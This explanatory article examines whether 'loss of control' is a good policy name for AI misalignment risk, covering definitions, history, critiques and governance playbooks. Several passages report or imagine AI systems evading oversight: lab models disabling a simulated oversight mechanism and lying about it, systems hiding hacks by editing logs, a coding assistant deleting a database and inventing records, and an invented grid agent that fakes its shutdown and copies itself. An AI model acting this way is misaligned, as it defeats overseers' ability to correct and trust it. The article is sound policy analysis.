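# The case for calling AI misalignment risk "loss of control" in policy

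## What "loss of control" means and how it became a policy term

In debates about artificial intelligence, loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be very difficult or impossible. Governments, lawmakers and AI companies also use the phrase more loosely for the danger from misaligned AI systems, which behave in ways nobody intended. Misalignment is a fault in a system, and loss of control is one possible result, much as a stroke is one possible result of high blood pressure. Official definitions also differ, and part of the argument over the phrase is about which one to use.

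### Misalignment and control

Misalignment is an AI system's tendency to behave in ways its developers, its users or society did not intend. It can arise because developers train modern AI systems on examples and feedback instead of writing their behaviour line by line. During training, an algorithm adjusts the system's internal settings until its outputs score well. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with more than 100 expert contributors, describes two ways this training goes wrong.

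AI misalignment can arise through goal misspecification, where the score used in training is a poor measure of what the developers want. In one experiment, feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, but didn't make its answers correct more often. Misalignment can also arise through goal misgeneralisation, where the system learns a different goal from the one its training was meant to teach. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

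Many cases of misalignment involve no loss of control. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him. No one had intended that, so the chatbot was misaligned, but its developer could still alter it or switch it off.

Control here means the power to alter an AI system or switch it off. People have that power when they can see what the system is doing, judge whether they want it done, and stop or correct it if they do not. British guidance to regulators in 2024 treated the ability to interrupt a system as vital however safe the system might be, as the House of Lords Library noted in a briefing for a January 2026 debate.

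Misalignment can exist without loss of control, and the reverse is also possible. Someone who wants to do harm, or who believes that humans should give way to machines, could instruct a capable system to resist all interference, and the system would be doing exactly what its user asked. Bengio and colleagues regard misalignment as the more common worry, but it is only part of their account. In the severe scenarios they have in mind, an AI system must have the capability to undermine human control and a propensity to use it, and people must have deployed the system where it has the opportunity to do so.

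### Active and passive loss of control

In active loss of control, AI systems themselves behave in ways that undermine human control. They might switch off the software that monitors them, hide what they are doing, or copy themselves to other machines so that a shutdown fails. Such a system is popularly called a rogue AI, meaning an autonomous system that pursues its own goals against the people meant to direct it.

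Experts disagree sharply about how likely loss of control is. Some think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Models have shown parts of the relevant behaviour in laboratory tests. When told to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, still judged that AI systems could not cause loss of control, mainly because agents lost track of what they were doing on long tasks. They also noted that the length of task an agent could handle had been doubling about every seven months.

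That judgement soon became outdated. In September 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper's *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* described AI systems that carry out elaborate hacks, edit their own logs to hide them and steal users' credentials, sometimes without being asked. This is not loss of control in the full sense, because people have continued to run and replace these systems. But some of the behaviours that active loss of control would require have now appeared outside the laboratory.

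In passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight because they delegate too much to AI, not because an AI resists them. The House of Lords Library, following the first International AI Safety Report, listed several ways this could happen. The systems' decisions may be too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to check. People may trust automated advice more than it deserves, which psychologists call automation bias. Or an organisation may automate more than it can supervise because it fears falling behind its competitors.

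Some evidence exists for the small-scale versions of these habits. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, which Bengio and colleagues cite, people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. In a clinical study, doctors who had worked with AI support for three months became about 6% worse at spotting tumours without it. Neither result comes close to showing that a whole society could lose control this way. But the second suggests that handing a task back to people might be harder than handing it to AI, because people may have lost the skill. Researchers call the society-wide version gradual disempowerment, the slow decline of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state.

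### Two cases

Two invented cases make the difference easier to hold on to.

In case A, a regional electricity grid company puts an AI agent in charge of the software that balances supply and demand. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, and this one can run code, open accounts on the company's cloud servers and send commands to substations. When engineers notice it cutting power to districts for no reason they can find, they order it to stop. The agent ignores the order and reports that it has shut down, while a copy of it carries on from a second server.

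Bengio and colleagues list energy grids among the critical settings where the stakes of deployment are highest, and say a misaligned system might resist shutdown. They also point to access and permissions, which in case A determine how much damage the agent can do before anyone stops it. If the engineers find both servers and disconnect them by midnight, case A is not loss of control in the strict sense. It is if the agent has spread to machines nobody can list, or if cutting it off would black out the region for weeks.

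Case B takes fifteen years. Lenders begin by letting an AI system score small loans, with an officer signing off on each one. The scores are good, so the officers overrule them less and less, and after a few years the lenders stop employing officers. Employers do the same with hiring, then with pay and dismissals, and ministries do it with benefit claims and eventually budgets. The systems come to rely on one another's outputs. The lender's model uses the employer's forecasts, and the ministry's model uses outputs from both. At some point the lending model, which its developers trained to keep defaults low, learns to refuse almost anyone with an irregular income, which no one intended and no one is in a position to notice.

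By the fifteenth year nobody can check or reverse these decisions. Every system in case B would still stop if ordered to, but loans, wages and pensions would stop too, and the people who knew how to run those by hand have retired.

Both cases involve misalignment, and in both people may end up unable to regain control. The cases differ in speed, in the number of systems and institutions involved, and in whether any AI works against the people in charge. In case A, somebody also knows at some point that something has gone wrong, which may never happen in case B.

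### How the phrase entered policy

In the early decades of computing, Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the worry that humans could lose control of machines. The phrase "loss of control" became an established term in government in the autumn of 2023, as the United Kingdom prepared to host the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On 24 October, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), a short paper by a group of leading AI scientists, warned of risks including an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems, according to a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The next day, the UK government published *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper with a section headed "Loss of control", though it said the paper did not represent its policy.

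Officials chose two categories of risk for the summit on 1 and 2 November. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* lists them as misuse, where a bad actor uses AI to do harm, and loss of control, which it ties to systems "we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions". Officials left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other international bodies and national governments. The international Bletchley Declaration used more cautious wording, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", but "loss of control" was the phrase that remained in use.

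Scholars call a choice like this framing. The name and typical example used to present a problem affect what people notice and do about it. "Loss of control" came with a typical example almost from the start. The Gradient Institute's recommendations for the summit illustrated the category with advanced AI systems that pursue goals at odds with those of humans and evade attempts to contain them. This is case A on a larger scale. The discussion paper from the same autumn also allowed for case B, since one of its two headings under loss of control concerned humans handing over control to misaligned systems.

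The summit also produced an ongoing series of reports. As host, the UK government (2025) commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead the first International AI Safety Report, which was published on 29 January 2025. That report and its February 2026 successor each included a section on loss of control. During 2025 the term also entered legislation and regulation, through California's Senate Bill 53 and the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. Its meaning was still unsettled in July 2025, when the research organisation RAND, reporting to the British government on how to prepare for loss of control incidents, recommended that governments and developers agree on a clear, shared definition.

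The idea behind the phrase moved into national security on 16 October 2025, when Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, used his annual speech on threats to raise the prospect of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He said that he was not forecasting Hollywood film plots, and that AI might cause harm without meaning to. The next day, a report of the speech in Insurance Journal (2025) also mentioned technology leaders' warnings of a "Terminator" future. One news story proves little about how readers understood McCallum, but it shows how easily the film came up even after he had tried to rule out such comparisons.

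The term has stayed in official use since. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in July, has a section on assessing the risk of loss of control. On 30 November 2026, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must rally behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office.

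Burnham's immediate concern was recursive self-improvement. The AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, published a *Technical primer* the same day that describes this as the full automation of AI research, with AI systems building better AI systems without needing human intervention. The institute had written to Burnham the day before. According to Burnham, as reported in ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), the institute believes, but is not certain, that AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee them. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. The first of its four proposed guardrails is that AI does what people want and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in, which covers both alignment and control. The other three concern openness about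 risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. President Trump has dismissed the need for any international guardrails.

Burnham could have been describing either passive or active loss of control. Recursive self-improvement would begin with companies choosing to delegate, and Piper objects to OpenAI and Anthropic's plans to hand most of their research to AI and supervise it less. That delegation would be a passive loss of control, but it would become active if the AI systems then worked to keep people out.

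The dispute is about whether "loss of control" is a good name for the whole danger from misaligned AI. Critics say that it makes people think of a single rogue machine breaking free, as in case A, and so overlook failures like case B, while those who would keep the name can answer them in four ways:

1. Concrete scenarios are what policymakers can act on.
2. Most of what is at stake lies in the worst outcomes.
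3. Slow failures end in irreversible loss of control anyway.
4. The term always covered slow failures too.

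## The objection: the phrase makes people think only of rogue AI

Critics can raise three objections to the name "loss of control", any of which could be true while the others are false. The first is that people who use the phrase usually mean a takeover by AI and seldom define control. The second is that dramatic scenarios distract from the ordinary ways society comes to depend on AI. The third is that governments preparing for a rogue system will choose protections that do little against slow failures.

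None of the critics discussed here asks governments to drop the phrase, and some of them use it themselves. The case against it as a name for misalignment risk is partly an inference from their writing on related questions, such as how researchers define control and write about human extinction.

### The conceptual charge

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) write in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that discussions of AI loss of control typically concern takeover by capable, misaligned systems. Most of the definitions they collect describe people failing to oversee or constrain an AI system. Few specify what control is or exactly what people would lose.

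Their own definition of control starts from what people want, not from the machine. People are in control if they can set realistic goals that aren't certain to happen anyway, and then reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of states, that someone wants. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen anyway. A lottery winner did not control the draw, because nobody can reliably win lotteries without cheating. And nobody is in control of a plan to travel faster than light, because the goal is unrealistic.

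Chin and colleagues separate the entity, which sets a goal, from the system it uses to reach that goal. An entity can be a person, a company, a government or a loose community such as the world's mathematicians. A system can be a thermostat or a ministry full of people. To be in control, an entity needs four things:

1. It can set goals, and change them when circumstances change. A traveller stuck in traffic who books a later flight keeps control of the holiday, while one who insists on the original flight may lose the holiday too.
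2. Its system has a working control loop, which senses what is happening, decides what to do, acts, and then starts again.
3. Its system has what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to cope with whatever its surroundings produce. A heater that cannot keep up with a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that takes one reading a year.
4. The goals of the system's parts are sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole. A delivery company loses control of a delivery if the driver decides to steal the load.

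"Alignment" has a broader meaning in this list than is usual in AI safety, because drivers and departments can be misaligned as well as machines.

The definition can also be stated formally, using a function *f*(*g*, *s*) that takes a goal *g* and a system *s* and returns "yes" if the system can reliably achieve the goal. An entity is in control of *g* if it has some system *s* available for which *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes. An entity can therefore control one goal and not another, even when one is a step towards the other. So it makes little sense to ask whether people have lost control without specifying which people and which goal.

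Loss of control does not require an AI to gain control. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts that have to deal with AI-generated evidence. Because fake evidence is easy to make and hard to check, a court could lose the ability to reach sound verdicts even though no AI is trying to influence it. In a milder case, the payments company Klarna lost some control over the quality of its customer service without its AI assistant gaining any. Klarna reported that the assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. The company shrank its workforce, later admitted that it had gone too far, and started hiring again.

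By Chin and colleagues' definition, case A is less serious than it sounds. The grid company's goal is to keep every district supplied. Its engineers can still set that goal, but their control loop has broken in two places: the agent's false report corrupts what they can sense, and their order to stop has no effect. Alignment has also failed, since the agent is part of the company's own system and works against the company's goal. If the agent has spread to more machines than the engineers can track, they also lack requisite variety. If they disconnect both servers by midnight, this is not loss of control in the strict sense, but by Chin and colleagues' definition the company lost control for an evening and regained it. The country as a whole never lost control.

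Case B is much worse. Every system in it obeys an order to stop, so a definition based only on whether people can constrain the AI gives an unclear answer. But the government wants people who could repay a loan to be able to get one, and nobody detects that the lending model is refusing almost everyone with an irregular income. The officers who could have judged those applications differently have gone, so the system has lost the variety they provided. The only intervention left is to switch everything off, which would stop wages and pensions and so defeat goals that matter more. The lending model pursues low defaults in a way that conflicts with what the government wants, which is a failure of alignment. Changing the goals has also become difficult because, as Chin and colleagues note, an institution that has spent heavily on an AI system built around certain goals may be unwilling or unable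 to redirect it. None of the four requirements is met, even though no AI has tried to seize control.

Under this definition, the loss of control also starts earlier. A self-employed woman whom the model wrongly turns down in the sixth year has already lost some control over her life, nine years before the decisions become irreversible. In a similar real case, the Dutch authorities used AI between 2013 and 2019 to flag high-risk welfare applicants, and they wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud.

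The drawback of all this is breadth. Chin and colleagues accept that people lose control when they miss trains, and that governments lose it when they lose elections. This is consistent, but a category that broad can't be used to set policy priorities without a severity threshold from elsewhere. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) offers one, with a "bounded" grade for very damaging events that people could still contain, perhaps at great cost, and a "strict" grade for permanent ones that end in human extinction. Case B fits neither grade well, because it may be permanent without killing everyone.

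Chin and colleagues' evidence about what people typically mean when they discuss loss of control is also thin. They cite two papers, and one is Chin's own *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which treats "gradual loss of control" as a separate pathway involving many AI systems and no single defining event. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) likewise finds both active and passive loss of control in the literature, and both sudden takeover and slow accumulation.

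The conceptual charge succeeds only if the narrow meaning dominates in the documents that officials write and use, and the definitions in those documents exclude failures like case B. Showing that a definition never explains the word "control" would not be enough, because such a definition could still cover both cases.

### The attention charge

Even if policymakers define "loss of control" broadly, people may still picture only rogue AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* keeps the phrase and says that loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually. It also says that people in AI policy often think of it as speculative and close to science fiction. That second observation is useful evidence for the critics because it comes from an organisation that doesn't object to the phrase.

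The most detailed criticism of the rogue AI picture itself is *AI going rogue?* by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed the unstated assumptions behind academic writing on existential risk from AI, meaning risks on the scale of human extinction. On 27 September 2024 they searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science for work that mentioned AI together with existential risk, catastrophic risk or human extinction, and for the terms "uncontrollable AI" and "rogue AI" and their variants. The search found 233 items. After removing duplicates, screening abstracts and excluding papers that did not meet their criteria, they kept 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each of these papers, using a shared coding sheet.

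Bareis and colleagues coded each paper on three questions: how it defined AI and tied it to existential risk, how it handled timing and probability, and what it said about the material, economic and political conditions that AI depends on. Many papers portrayed machines and humans as rivals. A considerable share brought in consciousness, sentience or autonomy, often without explaining how a machine would acquire them. Estimates of dates and probabilities were very common, and some papers warned of a sudden, unstoppable jump in capability. Hardly any paper discussed who owns the infrastructure, where the chips and money come from, or how politics shapes what companies build. One of the few exceptions compared out-of-control AI to a market economy driven by the pursuit of returns.

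From this they argue that the public and politicians have limited attention, so attention to one imagined future leaves less for other futures and for present problems. Words like "rogue" and "apocalyptic" attract that attention easily, and AI companies can use them to promote their own importance. Bareis and colleagues want the discussion to move from the worst conceivable outcome to how institutions build AI into their work. In case B, that means asking early why the lender, the employer and the ministry all feed their systems with one another's outputs. Asking why also helps in case A, where somebody chose to give a single agent both cloud accounts and access to substations.

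The review is limited evidence against the phrase "loss of control". Bareis and colleagues did not search for that phrase. They did search for "rogue AI", so it is unsurprising that they found papers about it. Their sample contains academic articles, not policy documents, and predates the first International AI Safety Report. They describe tendencies without saying how many of the 81 papers showed each one, and they acknowledge that critical scholars seem to publish outside the databases they searched. Some of what they call speculative has also become less so. The AI systems that Kelsey Piper described in September 2026 edited their own logs to hide what they had done, and they did not need consciousness to do it.

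The objection could hold even if rogue AI is possible, because it depends on attention to rogue AI coming at the expense of other problems. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) show how much a critic has to establish to prove such a trade-off. They reconstruct the popular argument that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does today. According to this argument, the talk has several effects that amount to distraction, including more investment in AI and legislative proposals aimed at future systems. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it takes anything away from present problems.

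Investment passes only the first of these tests. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction drove it. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and more money could pay for work on both present and future harms. Swoboda's co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call to pause the training of powerful AI, so the group is not neutral, but the three tests are still good ones.

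*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Hoes and Gilardi, who found that exposure to stories about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophes without making them less worried about current harms. This is some direct evidence against a simple trade-off in an individual's concerns, but it doesn't show what happens in a ministry, where budgets and ministers' time are limited. The finding also doesn't cover Case B, which is neither a current harm nor a sudden catastrophe. Case B begins as ordinary automation and might end in a permanent loss, and a reader could worry about both biased algorithms and robot uprisings without ever thinking of it.

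This objection needs evidence that the phrase "loss of control" makes officials think of rogue AI, and that they therefore give slow failures less attention than they otherwise would. The effect must also come from this phrase in particular. If officials would also think of rogue AI on hearing "misalignment" or "AI catastrophe", changing the name would not help.

### The remedies charge

The typical example of a danger also affects which protections seem sensible. Someone who has case A in mind will want developers to test whether an agent resists shutdown before anyone gives it access to a power grid. They will also want engineers to practise disconnecting it and to have a plan in case it doesn't stop. These are good precautions, but they do very little for case B, because the lending model would pass a shutdown test every year for fifteen years.

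Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues write in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that deliberate misuse and abrupt takeover have motivated most of the research on existential risk from AI, and also the work on governance, such as norms for testing whether systems are autonomous, misaligned or dangerously capable. They think a slow decline of human influence would call for "substantially different" research and policy, including efforts to measure and protect that influence.

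Chin and colleagues make a similar distinction between constraining AI and preserving people's control over the things they care about. They suggest that preserving control might involve organisations giving AI systems more responsibility in small, reversible steps, and keeping a way to do the work if they have to withdraw those systems. They also suggest obligations that grow with an AI company's importance to society, modelled on the extra capital that regulators have required of the biggest banks since the 2008 financial crisis. They cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the market for businesses' access to large language models by late 2025, which means that one company's mistake could affect many customers at once. In case B, measures like these might have kept some loan officers employed and stopped three institutions from relying on the same chain of predictions.

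Requiring a human signature is not enough to preserve control in this sense. In May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, Starbucks Korea advertised a tumbler it called a "tank", with a slogan that, according to the company's investigation, came from a generative AI tool. Chin and colleagues recount that seven people had reportedly taken part in a four-stage approval process. Some signed off without opening the attachments, and somebody reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval. A rule that a person must approve each loan in case B could weaken in the same way while still looking like oversight on paper.

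The two kinds of remedy overlap. An engineer with the authority and skill to overrule a machine helps guard against both a rogue agent and gradual dependence on AI, and a company that rehearses a shutdown may discover how much it can no longer do by hand. A critic therefore has to show that policies labeled "loss of control" concentrate on tests and emergency plans, and that these do little to address slow failures.

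The hardest part of this objection to prove is that the phrase led governments to favor tests of AI systems over protections for human influence. Officials at Bletchley in 2023 left mass automation to other bodies, so those protections may exist under headings like employment, competition or consumer credit. Governments also have practical reasons to prefer tests. Only a few companies build the most capable systems, and an official can ask each of them for a test result. Case B involves thousands of institutions, none of which has done anything worse than save money. Governments might well have started with tests even if they had never heard the phrase "loss of control".

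## The reply that concrete scenarios give policymakers something to act on

Critics complain that "loss of control" makes people picture a particular kind of event, but according to this reply, this is an advantage because officials can turn such an event into tasks for specific people. For example, a government can order a company to test whether its agent obeys a command to stop, and to call a particular office if it doesn't. A general order to prevent misalignment would not be useful.

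This argument is inferred from how policy researchers use the term, and no one discussed here offers it as a defence of the phrase. The clearest example is Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models can deceive people and evade safety tests. In its summary of *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Apollo says the result turns loss of control from "an abstract concept into a structured governance problem".

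The argument runs in five steps:

1. Someone writes a scenario: who deploys an AI system, what it does wrong, and who suffers.
2. Analysts turn the scenario into a threat model, a step-by-step account of how the harm comes about.
3. Each step in the threat model would leave traces, and these are the warning signs.
4. Officials and companies agree in advance how much of a warning sign is too much, which gives them a threshold.
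5. A law or agreement names the body that must watch for the threshold and the body that must act when a system crosses it.

Each step depends on the ones before it. Without a threat model, nobody knows what to measure. Without a threshold, an operator can explain away each bad sign, and if no body is named to make the decision, everyone can assume that somebody else has made it. A critic could accept all of this and still object that the approach works only for dangers that somebody can describe in a scenario.

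### Planning for an incident

Emergency planners already use concrete scenarios. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), an early attempt to apply their methods to AI, examined whether the US federal government could detect and respond to AI threats to national security. It drew on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts prepare for events without knowing what form they will take or when they will happen. Loss of control was the first of its three scenarios. RAND has since run exercises called Day After AGI (artificial general intelligence), in which participants play senior members of the US National Security Council who must recommend a response to an acute crisis.

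Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, looked at what governments and developers would need once such a crisis began. They found gaps at three stages:

- **Detection.** Experts do not agree on which abilities could lead to loss of control or on the best warning signs. Governments rely on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use.
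- **Escalation.** No clear threshold exists for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.
- **Containment.** Ordinary security tools such as firewalls may not be enough, and containment could fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

Somani and colleagues can say who should fill most of these gaps. Developers should write and rehearse escalation procedures. Governments should consider making incident reports compulsory and should protect employees who report dangers. The reply is most persuasive here, because a minister could have civil servants start on the list immediately. But the whole list presupposes an incident that begins on a particular day and that somebody could report.

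### Apollo's playbook

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who wrote the playbook, began by reviewing 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for scenarios. They kept those that explained in detail how the outcome came about and fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control from legislation and expert reports, which left 40. They counted a scenario as concrete if they could estimate what the outcome would cost, and 12 of the 40 qualified.

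They plotted the 12 by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Both axes use a logarithmic scale of dollars:

position = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A harm that costs $550 trillion, slightly more than Stix and colleagues' estimate for human extinction, scores 100. One of their 12 scenarios closely resembles case A, in which an AI agent that balances a regional electricity grid ignores an order to stop. In the scenario, American utilities give AI systems control of the grid, the systems turn out to pursue the wrong target, and some of them block human intervention as blackouts spread. Stix and colleagues assumed that between 5% and 15% of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union would go unmet for three months. They valued each missing megawatt-hour at $10,000 to $15,000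 and took the midpoint of the resulting range, about $2.26 trillion, which scores about 84 by their formula.

It scores 84 on both axes because Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for severity and persistence. The scenarios they found seldom gave enough detail to estimate persistence separately. All 12 points therefore lie on a diagonal line, and the graph cannot show a harm that is mild but very hard to stop, such as the early years of case B, in which lenders, employers and ministries gradually hand their decisions to AI systems. Stix and colleagues list mismatches between severity and persistence as a subject for future research.

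Stix and colleagues divide the line into three degrees. "Deviation" covers harm that is limited and easy to contain, up to about $1.4 billion (62 on their scale), a threshold they adapted from an American assessment of national risks. "Bounded" loss of control lies above that and contains eight of the 12 scenarios, including the blackouts. "Strict" loss of control contains the other four, all of which end in human extinction. Because none of the 12 fell below $1.4 billion, they infer that deviation should not count as loss of control. This inference is weaker than it looks, since people who write about the dangers of advanced AI have little reason to describe small accidents.

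Apollo argues that each degree of loss of control calls for different legal duties, and that confusing them would lead governments to overreact to minor failures and prepare too little for serious ones.

The playbook's practical advice avoids an awkward problem, which is that researchers do not agree on which abilities make an AI system dangerous, or at what level. Stix and colleagues therefore concentrate on three things that the people deploying a system can already decide:

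- **Deployment context** is the system's setting and its job there. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army is a smaller risk than one that helps to choose targets.
- **Affordances** are the resources through which a system can affect the world, such as internet access or the ability to run code.
- **Permissions** are the actions it may take with those resources.

Stix and colleagues give the example of an assistant that manages somebody's email. It has to send and receive messages, but it doesn't need general internet access or permission to delete anything, because archiving clears an inbox just as well and a person can undo it. They expect commercial pressure to gradually weaken such limits until society reaches what they call a "state of vulnerability". But the limits have little downside now, and adopting them requires no agreement about what future systems will be able to do.

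### Warning levels

The Institute for Security and Technology took up the third and fourth steps in February 2026. It borrowed a method that American intelligence analysts developed during the Cold War to anticipate attacks. The analysts listed what an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as moving forces or building up equipment, and then watched for those actions. An "indicator" is a behaviour to watch for, and an "indication" is a documented case of it.

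The institute proposes seven indicators for AI: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a wrongly learned goal, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. It combines them into warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1 the behaviours appear only in research. At level 2 they also occur in isolated incidents in real use, and at level 3 those incidents form consistent patterns. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, concealment and measurable harm. At level 5 corrective measures no longer work and harm is large-scale. The institute takes no position on which level the world has reached.

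One of the institute's own examples shows how hard it would be to decide which level applies. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database after repeated instructions to change nothing. It then invented more than 4,000 user records to hide the loss and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. The institute calls the event isolated and quickly contained, which suggests level 2. But it also finds three indicators in the event, and its description of level 4 includes concealment, measurable harm and three indicators in a single case. It does not specify how many of those conditions are enough for level 4.

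Stix and colleagues classify the same deletion as deviation, which they don't count as loss of control, though they accept that such events may be early warnings. An official who had read both documents would know what to look for but not whether to raise the alarm.

This disagreement matters because a precise scenario protects against a danger that Stix and colleagues themselves point out. If the term "loss of control" stays vague, people may raise false alarms over events that fall well short of it, and others may then dismiss the whole subject as speculation.

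### Two cases, five steps

Case A goes through the five steps quickly, while case B slows down at the fourth.

| Step | Case A: the grid agent | Case B: lenders, employers and ministries |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | An agent cuts power, ignores an order to stop and reports that it has shut down | Institutions automate their decisions over fifteen years, until nobody can check or reverse them |
| Threat model | The agent can command substations and open cloud accounts, so a copy survives on a second server | Officers overrule the AI less, then leave; the systems use one another's outputs; a faulty model goes unnoticed |
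| Warning signs | Commands that arrive after the order to stop; a server nobody asked for | Fewer corrections by officers; refusals of people who would have repaid; staff who can no longer do the work by hand |
| Threshold | One such command | Nobody knows; a regulator would have to choose |
| Who watches | The company's control room | Each institution for its own system; no one for all of them together |
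| Who acts | The company, then the energy regulator or an emergency office | Several regulators, each with part of the problem |

In case A, the playbook's questions expose the weak point before anything goes wrong, which is the agent's ability to open cloud accounts. An agent that balances electricity has no obvious need for this ability. Stix and colleagues give it as an example of how a system could allocate resources to itself, and without it the agent could not have set up its second server. The alarm is simple too, provided that it doesn't depend on the agent's own report. A meter at the substation, which the agent cannot alter, would show that commands were still arriving. A single command is enough to raise the alarm, because no innocent explanation would justify waiting. The company already has people in its control room at night.

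None of this guarantees that the response would work. If the agent has spread to machines that nobody can list, the engineers may have no good way to stop it, even though they will know whom to call.

Case B has things to measure, though it has no such moment. Suppose loan officers overruled the AI on 8% of applications in the first year and on 1% in the fifth. Either the AI has improved or the officers have stopped reading the applications. The lender could find out which by including some applications with deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many the officers catch. To test the lending model itself, the lender could approve a small random sample of the people the model would refuse and see how many repay. If most of those with irregular incomes repay, the model is wrong about them. Once a year, the lender could also process a week's applications without the AI to see how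 much of the work its staff can still do.

A lender could run all three checks, and a financial regulator could require them. The playbook would support this, since Stix and colleagues advise organisations to weigh any reduction in human oversight against its benefits and to repeat that assessment regularly. They also note that a European Union cybersecurity directive counts banking and public administration among its highly critical sectors, so at least two of the three institutions in case B could qualify as high-stakes settings.

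The institute's indicators would also help a little. The institute describes an AI system that distributes humanitarian aid and learns to favour fast deliveries over people who are hard to reach, and nobody notices because monitoring is weak. The faulty lending model in case B has much the same defect. But all seven indicators concern the behaviour of AI systems, so none would detect that a lender had dismissed its last loan officer, even though the institute distinguishes losing control *of* an AI from losing control *to* AI as people gradually give up their authority.

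It is harder to say who would watch the connections between the three institutions' systems. A banking supervisor does not normally inspect a ministry, and an auditor of public spending has no reason to examine private payrolls. Each might find its own part of the system in good order. Chin and colleagues observe that humanity as a whole has "no defined locus of authority", so nobody sets its goals or oversees its control. But a national government could assign one body to trace which important systems depend on which others. Stix and colleagues recommend a similar check for failures that spread between connected systems, although they address it to whoever is planning a particular deployment.

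The threshold is even harder to identify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists finding the tipping points as research still needed on gradual disempowerment, and warns that people might not detect the decline until they have already given up their authority. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts human agency on a scale from 0, where people have no meaningful influence, to 1, where they have a great deal, but offers the scale only as "conceptual shorthand". It also does not count dependence or temporary delegation as a permanent loss. That definition is sensible, but in the sixth year of case B a regulator would be able to see only dependence and delegation. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) does posit a critical level of institutional capacity below which recovery becomes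 infeasible, but that level applies to a simulation, not to any real ministry.

However, regulators don't always wait for a natural tipping point. The $1.4 billion line between deviation and bounded loss of control is a convention that Stix and colleagues took from disaster planning, and they say that none of their boundaries is exact. A regulator could likewise choose an arbitrary threshold and require every large lender to show that its staff can handle a tenth of its applications unaided. Lenders would complain about the cost, but the rule would give them a duty and a deadline. Policymakers can therefore act on case B, though it needs more work first than case A does.

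### What the method leaves out

Stix and colleagues put human disempowerment outside the scope of the playbook, citing its uncertain nature and their own method. They reviewed 130 works, including *Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. Their open questions include how to quantify disempowerment that does not end in extinction.

A defender of the phrase can argue that since researchers trying to give policymakers something usable found the slow loss of human influence too uncertain to include, a government with limited time might reasonably begin elsewhere. A critic can point out that Stix and colleagues included only outcomes they could price. In case B, people mostly lose the ability to question a decision, which has no obvious price. An official who learned about loss of control from the 12 scenarios would then plan for blackouts and pandemics rather than for that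 loss.

Stix and colleagues' treatment of one scenario supports the critic's point. Its author, Leonard Dung, defines permanent disempowerment as any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future. Dung thinks extinction is its most likely form, and Stix and colleagues priced it as extinction, at $543.5 trillion. They gave no separate price for a future in which everyone survives but humanity has permanently lost control of its future, which Dung's definition also covers.

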